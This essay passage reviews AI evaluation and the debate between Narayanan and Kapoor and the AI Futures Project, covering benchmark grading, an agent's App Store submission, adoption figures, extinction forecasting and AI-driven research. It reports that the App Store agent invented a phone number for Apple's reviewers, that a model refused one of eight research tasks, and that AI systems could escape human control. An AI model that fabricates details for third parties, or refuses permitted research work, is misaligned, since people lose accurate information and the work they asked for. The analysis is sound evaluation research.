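The team then found grading mistakes in nine tasks. The automatic grader had rejected some correct answers over tiny rounding differences, and one task was impossible because the data had disappeared from the web. After corrections, Opus 4.5 scored 95%. Its score had risen 53 points with no change to the model, 36 from changing the agent software and 17 from correcting the grading. Many of the grading errors had gone unnoticed because weaker agents rarely got far enough to expose them.

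The effect of the software varies. Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code, and METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's equivalent beat METR's own software on its tasks. Kapoor wasn't sure why Opus 4.5 gained so much, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code. If so, outside testers who run every model with the same software, as the Princeton team did, may underrate some models. The team has since paused adding new models to its leaderboard, according to Princeton's *HAL*.

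An agent that solves CORE-Bench may still fail to reproduce a typical paper, because the benchmark excludes papers whose code took more than 45 minutes to run and requires only some of each paper's results. But sceptics would also have been wrong to quote the 42% as the limit of what AI could do, since AI exceeded it within about a week.

### One long task in the real world

As models outgrow simple tests, Kapoor and colleagues argue, evaluators need richer ones. They distinguish five levels:

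1. Question-and-answer benchmarks test broad knowledge cheaply, but people rarely use a chatbot by giving it multiple-choice questions.
2. Open-ended chat benchmarks allow freer answers, usually in short conversations.
3. Outcome-only agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, check whether the agent finished the task.
4. Agent benchmarks with log analysis also have testers examine the record of what the agent did, which can reveal cheating or an irrelevant obstacle.
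5. Open-world evaluations use one or a few long, real-world tasks, and people judge them mainly by reading what the agent did.

Kapoor and 16 other researchers started a project called CRUX to run tests of the fifth kind. For the first, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and had its own virtual Mac and email account. The researchers spent about eight hours setting this up and did two practice runs.

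The agent produced a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in 45 minutes, for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it, and the agent checked for updates every five minutes, which brought the total cost to about $1,000. The agent made two errors: it lost track of the login details the team had given it and needed help, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The team told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing, since spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way.

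The count of two errors is generous, because the app also has a sound switch that does nothing and the agent made a store screenshot with visible formatting faults. People stepped in five times, but Kapoor and colleagues count only one. They blame the other four on Apple's rules or on their own set-up, as when the agent program crashed and somebody had to restart it. That is fair if the aim is to measure what agents can do at their best, but a business would have to pay someone to step in all five times.

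A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed. An agent with only a 20% success rate on this task could still pass a single trial. For the same reason, running two agents once each can't show which is better. Other researchers can't repeat the test exactly, because websites and Apple's reviewers change. Reading the logs helps, but logs from long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the team found the invented phone number only in a later round of review.

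People can also disagree about what such a test was for. Carlini's compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but users complained that it failed on "hello world", the standard beginner's program. Kapoor and colleagues think the project was impressive as a test of long unsupervised work, but less so as software for people to use. They also think that stating its purpose in advance would have avoided much of the argument.

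### Counting users or counting hours

Another way to test a claim about AI's importance is to look at how much people use it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a widely reported finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of these users used it rarely, and the same study estimated that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

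In an office of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, that would be 20 to 140 hours out of 4,000. If 40 of them used AI, they would average half an hour to three and a half hours each. The study's estimate of the gain in labour productivity, 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, is a quarter of the share of hours, so it effectively assumes that AI makes an hour of work about 25% more productive.

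The study also reported that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that the comparison leaves out hours of use. These are good reasons to doubt that AI spread faster, but they don't show that it spread more slowly.

Hours of use have become a worse measure since 2024, because someone can give an agent a task in a minute and leave it to work all afternoon. Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In his Seoul keynote, Narayanan said that software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues report that developers are publishing more iPhone apps than before, though the rate was still well below its 2016 peak. There is also some evidence that coding agents have made Apple's app reviews take longer. Rabanser and colleagues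 cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow where mistakes can do serious harm, partly because of failures like Epic's sepsis tool. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", replied in 2025 that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, adoption among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year, and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Doctors can open a chatbot without the meetings, contracts and training that a hospital needs to install a sepsis tool.

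The figures for doctors and lawyers count users but don't measure how often they use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same complaint about the 40% figure. The AI Futures Project responds that time is the wrong measure, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon and a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Hours of use are relevant to productivity across the economy, but a single answer can change an important decision.

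The survey of doctors is real evidence against the prediction of slow adoption, because choosing a treatment is a high-stakes task and many doctors started using AI for it without waiting for their hospitals. It is much weaker evidence that hospitals will soon let AI decide alone, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision.

The AI Futures Project is concerned more with AI companies, governments and armed forces than with doctors. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models. If those models speed up AI research enough to start recursive self-improvement, as the group expects, measuring how many hours the average worker spends using a chatbot would give little warning.

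## The dispute with AI safety writers over risk and the pace of progress

Narayanan and Kapoor hold predictions about AI's future to the same standard as claims about hiring software. Many AI safety writers think future systems could escape human control and kill everyone, and they often estimate the probability. Many also expect AI to transform the world within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute both ideas, and events have since tested some of each side's claims.

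### Extinction as a percentage

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government owes the public an explanation when it limits people's freedom, for instance by restricting the release of AI models. A probability can be part of that explanation only if it comes from a sound method, and they think none of the possible methods works for existential risk from AI.

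Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident by counting accidents among similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class. Extinction by AI has no useful reference class, because the extinction of other animals is very weak evidence of whether people will build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size and how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Their judgement might deserve trust if they had a good track record, but predicting elections correctly is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

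Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who specialize in forecasting, was 0.38%. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and a quarter giving 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, although they spent months trying to persuade each other and could earn money by doing so. This persistent disagreement is good evidence that the estimates are unreliable, but it doesn't show that they are too high, and even 0.38% is about a 1 in 260 chance of human extinction.

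### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track record could expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make before the honest one had a 95% chance of getting the better score.

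The number of forecasts needed to detect the exaggeration depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues also used to score agents' confidence, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that detection would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, and they call the exaggeration "empirically undetectable".

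Their footnote gives only orders of magnitude. The number of forecasts needed is roughly 1.645² × V / d², where d is the average gap between the two scores, V is the variance of that gap, and 1.645 is the value for 95% confidence. With the logarithmic score, d is 0.01²/4, or 0.000025. Each forecaster's score has a variance of 0.25 (the footnote gives about 0.1), so V is 0.5. The number needed is therefore about two billion, twenty times their figure.

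However, they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get luckier events. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. V then falls from 0.5 to about 0.000025, and the number of forecasts falls to about 108,000.

| Scoring rule | Narayanan and Kapoor's figure | Different questions, recalculated | Same questions |
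|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 2 billion | 108,000 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 81,000 |

Only about 1,000 of those 100,000 or so questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest are irrelevant. The exaggerator expects ten of these 1,000 events to happen, and about five will. A tournament limited to unlikely events would need fewer questions, and fewer still if the events were extremely unlikely. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events expects three of them to happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened.

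So a track record can expose this kind of exaggeration, at least for ordinary rare events. But a forecaster who does well on those may not do well on extinction, and the lack of a reference class is still a strong objection to extinction forecasts.

### Is "negligible" a forecast?

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. She argued that a word like "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one, because readers take such words to mean very different numbers. Her example is a little unfair, since they wrote that policies should help "even if the risk is negligible" without claiming that it is. But they do make forecasts elsewhere in the essay. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they have no better reference class for that than their opponents do. They also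 say that an estimate of 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic, which implies a figure of around 0.015%.

Hickman also thinks forecasts are useful because they change with the evidence. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, but they doubt that forecasters will get similar evidence about extinction.

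In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, and contrasted it with nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replied that forecasts of nuclear war vary widely too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. It also pointed to early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global COVID pandemic too speculative to worry about. One warning that came true doesn't show how often such warnings do, but it is a good reason not to assume that an uncertain risk is safe to ignore.

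Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to build resilience, which means preparing society to cope with many kinds of shock. Both sides want AI companies to be more open and whistleblowers to have protection, but they disagree mainly about whether to restrict powerful AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable rule for making laws, but it doesn't help us estimate the size of the risk.

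### Can a normal technology move fast?

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new methods from the building of products and from diffusion, the spread of a technology into regular use. Different constraints limit the speed of each. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because practising on real roads is dangerous.

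The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars have taken so long because today's AI learns inefficiently from data, and that can improve. The comparison overstates how quickly teenagers learn, since they have had about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving before their first lesson. Better learning also wouldn't remove every delay, because researchers running a drug trial would still have to wait to see what happens to the patients. But the objection is stronger for AI research, much of which is done on computers.

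Narayanan and Kapoor also say that superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is incoherent, partly because intelligence has no single scale. The AI Futures Project replies that size has no single scale either, yet a jumbo jet is bigger than a person. This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence. Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that chance limits performance at many tasks and people are already close to the limit. They make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their critics see no reason for the limit to be at the human level, and note that human forecasting has improved since the 1980s.

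The deepest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and each generation of systems speeds up the development of the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to I. J. Good's argument about an "intelligence explosion". It warns that people use "self-improvement" for very different things, from a chatbot revising its own answer to agents that do AI research unaided. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected a self-improvement loop to start within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in research to grow gradually, without a single moment of take-off. The AI Futures Project agreed that the change would be gradual, but said that progress without sudden jumps can still be extremely fast.

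### What they agreed on

At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That November the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology at all if companies built and deployed it within a decade.

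They thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test not yet released. Progress has been at least that fast. The best models scored under 1% at the test's launch in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Narayanan and Kapoor had signed the prediction and added that high scores would not mean AI could replace workers, so these results don't count against them.

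Another shared prediction, that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science", has fared much worse. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and a computer checked every step, as the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

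A proof that an expert helped to steer isn't strictly an independent discovery, and some people would not count mathematics as science. But the proof was one result among many. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. For mathematics, the prediction already looks wrong, with more than two years left to run. It may still hold in fields where discoveries need slow experiments. Both sides shared the prediction, although the AI Futures Project had said that it agreed "only barely".

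### Can AI do AI research?

Computers can check a proof but not whether a research project was worth doing, so Narayanan and Kapoor's team devised the shadow evaluation, in which an agent takes on the research question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors review the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried this in July 2026 with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether a chatbot's personality can be broken down into separately controllable traits, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

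Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing credits. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers found their early ideas reasonable. But the agents gave up on those ideas too quickly. The agent studying changed data tried six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours, and then argued that no detector using the model's internal workings could beat ordinary methods. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own automated reviewer had never accepted a draft. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

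Kirgis and colleagues say that some of them are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and that this could have influenced the evaluation's design and their reading of the logs. The reviewers, who are also co-authors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The team published its reviews, but withheld one of the agents' papers and its detailed logs because the original study was not yet public.

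The agents were also not compared with people given the same six days. The original authors had spent months on their questions, so the rejections show that the agents fell short of a conference standard, but not that a person would have done better in that time.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on how well they choose experiments and learn from the results. Each model got a fixed problem and a score to improve, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the experiments. The 24 experts worked under the same conditions, with 40 hours on one powerful chip, and the best expert attempt on each of the eight tasks was the baseline. If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model was twice as efficient.

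By this measure Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new method among 540 of the models' submissions, but they found none among the human submissions either. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, as real research often does, the efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell by about half. This result is more telling, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

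These results are compatible with the rejected papers. Opus 4.8, the model behind both papers, scored 0.84 on *TasteVal*, almost level with the best experts. The same model can evidently do well when somebody else has chosen the problem and defined success, but badly when it has to judge whether its own work is good. *TasteVal* can show how models compare with people on problems that somebody else has defined, and how fast the models are improving. A shadow evaluation can reveal failures in a whole project, but two projects can't establish how common those failures are. Nobody has published a shadow evaluation of Opus 5.5.

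Other work also suggests that choosing the question is harder for AI than designing the study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests the opposite, since AI proposals matched researchers' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. However, it scored the proposals by their similarity to what people later published, so a good idea that nobody else had would have scored badly.

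How much this matters depends on what AI companies need to make progress. If improving measurable scores is enough, *TasteVal* is the better guide. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) doubt that it is enough. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a job limits the speed of the whole. If AI did half of all research work a hundred times faster and the other half at the old speed, research overall would go less than twice as fast. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skills they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast.

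### Where the two sides stood in November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved later, then earlier. In the joint statement, the project's three authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than they had said in April 2025. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

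Kapoor and colleagues said the same day that they still think people and organisations will change too slowly for society to transform as fast as AI improves. They say they take recursive self-improvement (RSI) seriously and want early warning of it, so they plan to repeat the shadow evaluations regularly with newer models. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written, in a passage that Asterisk reprinted with the joint statement, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely "if RSI is achieved".
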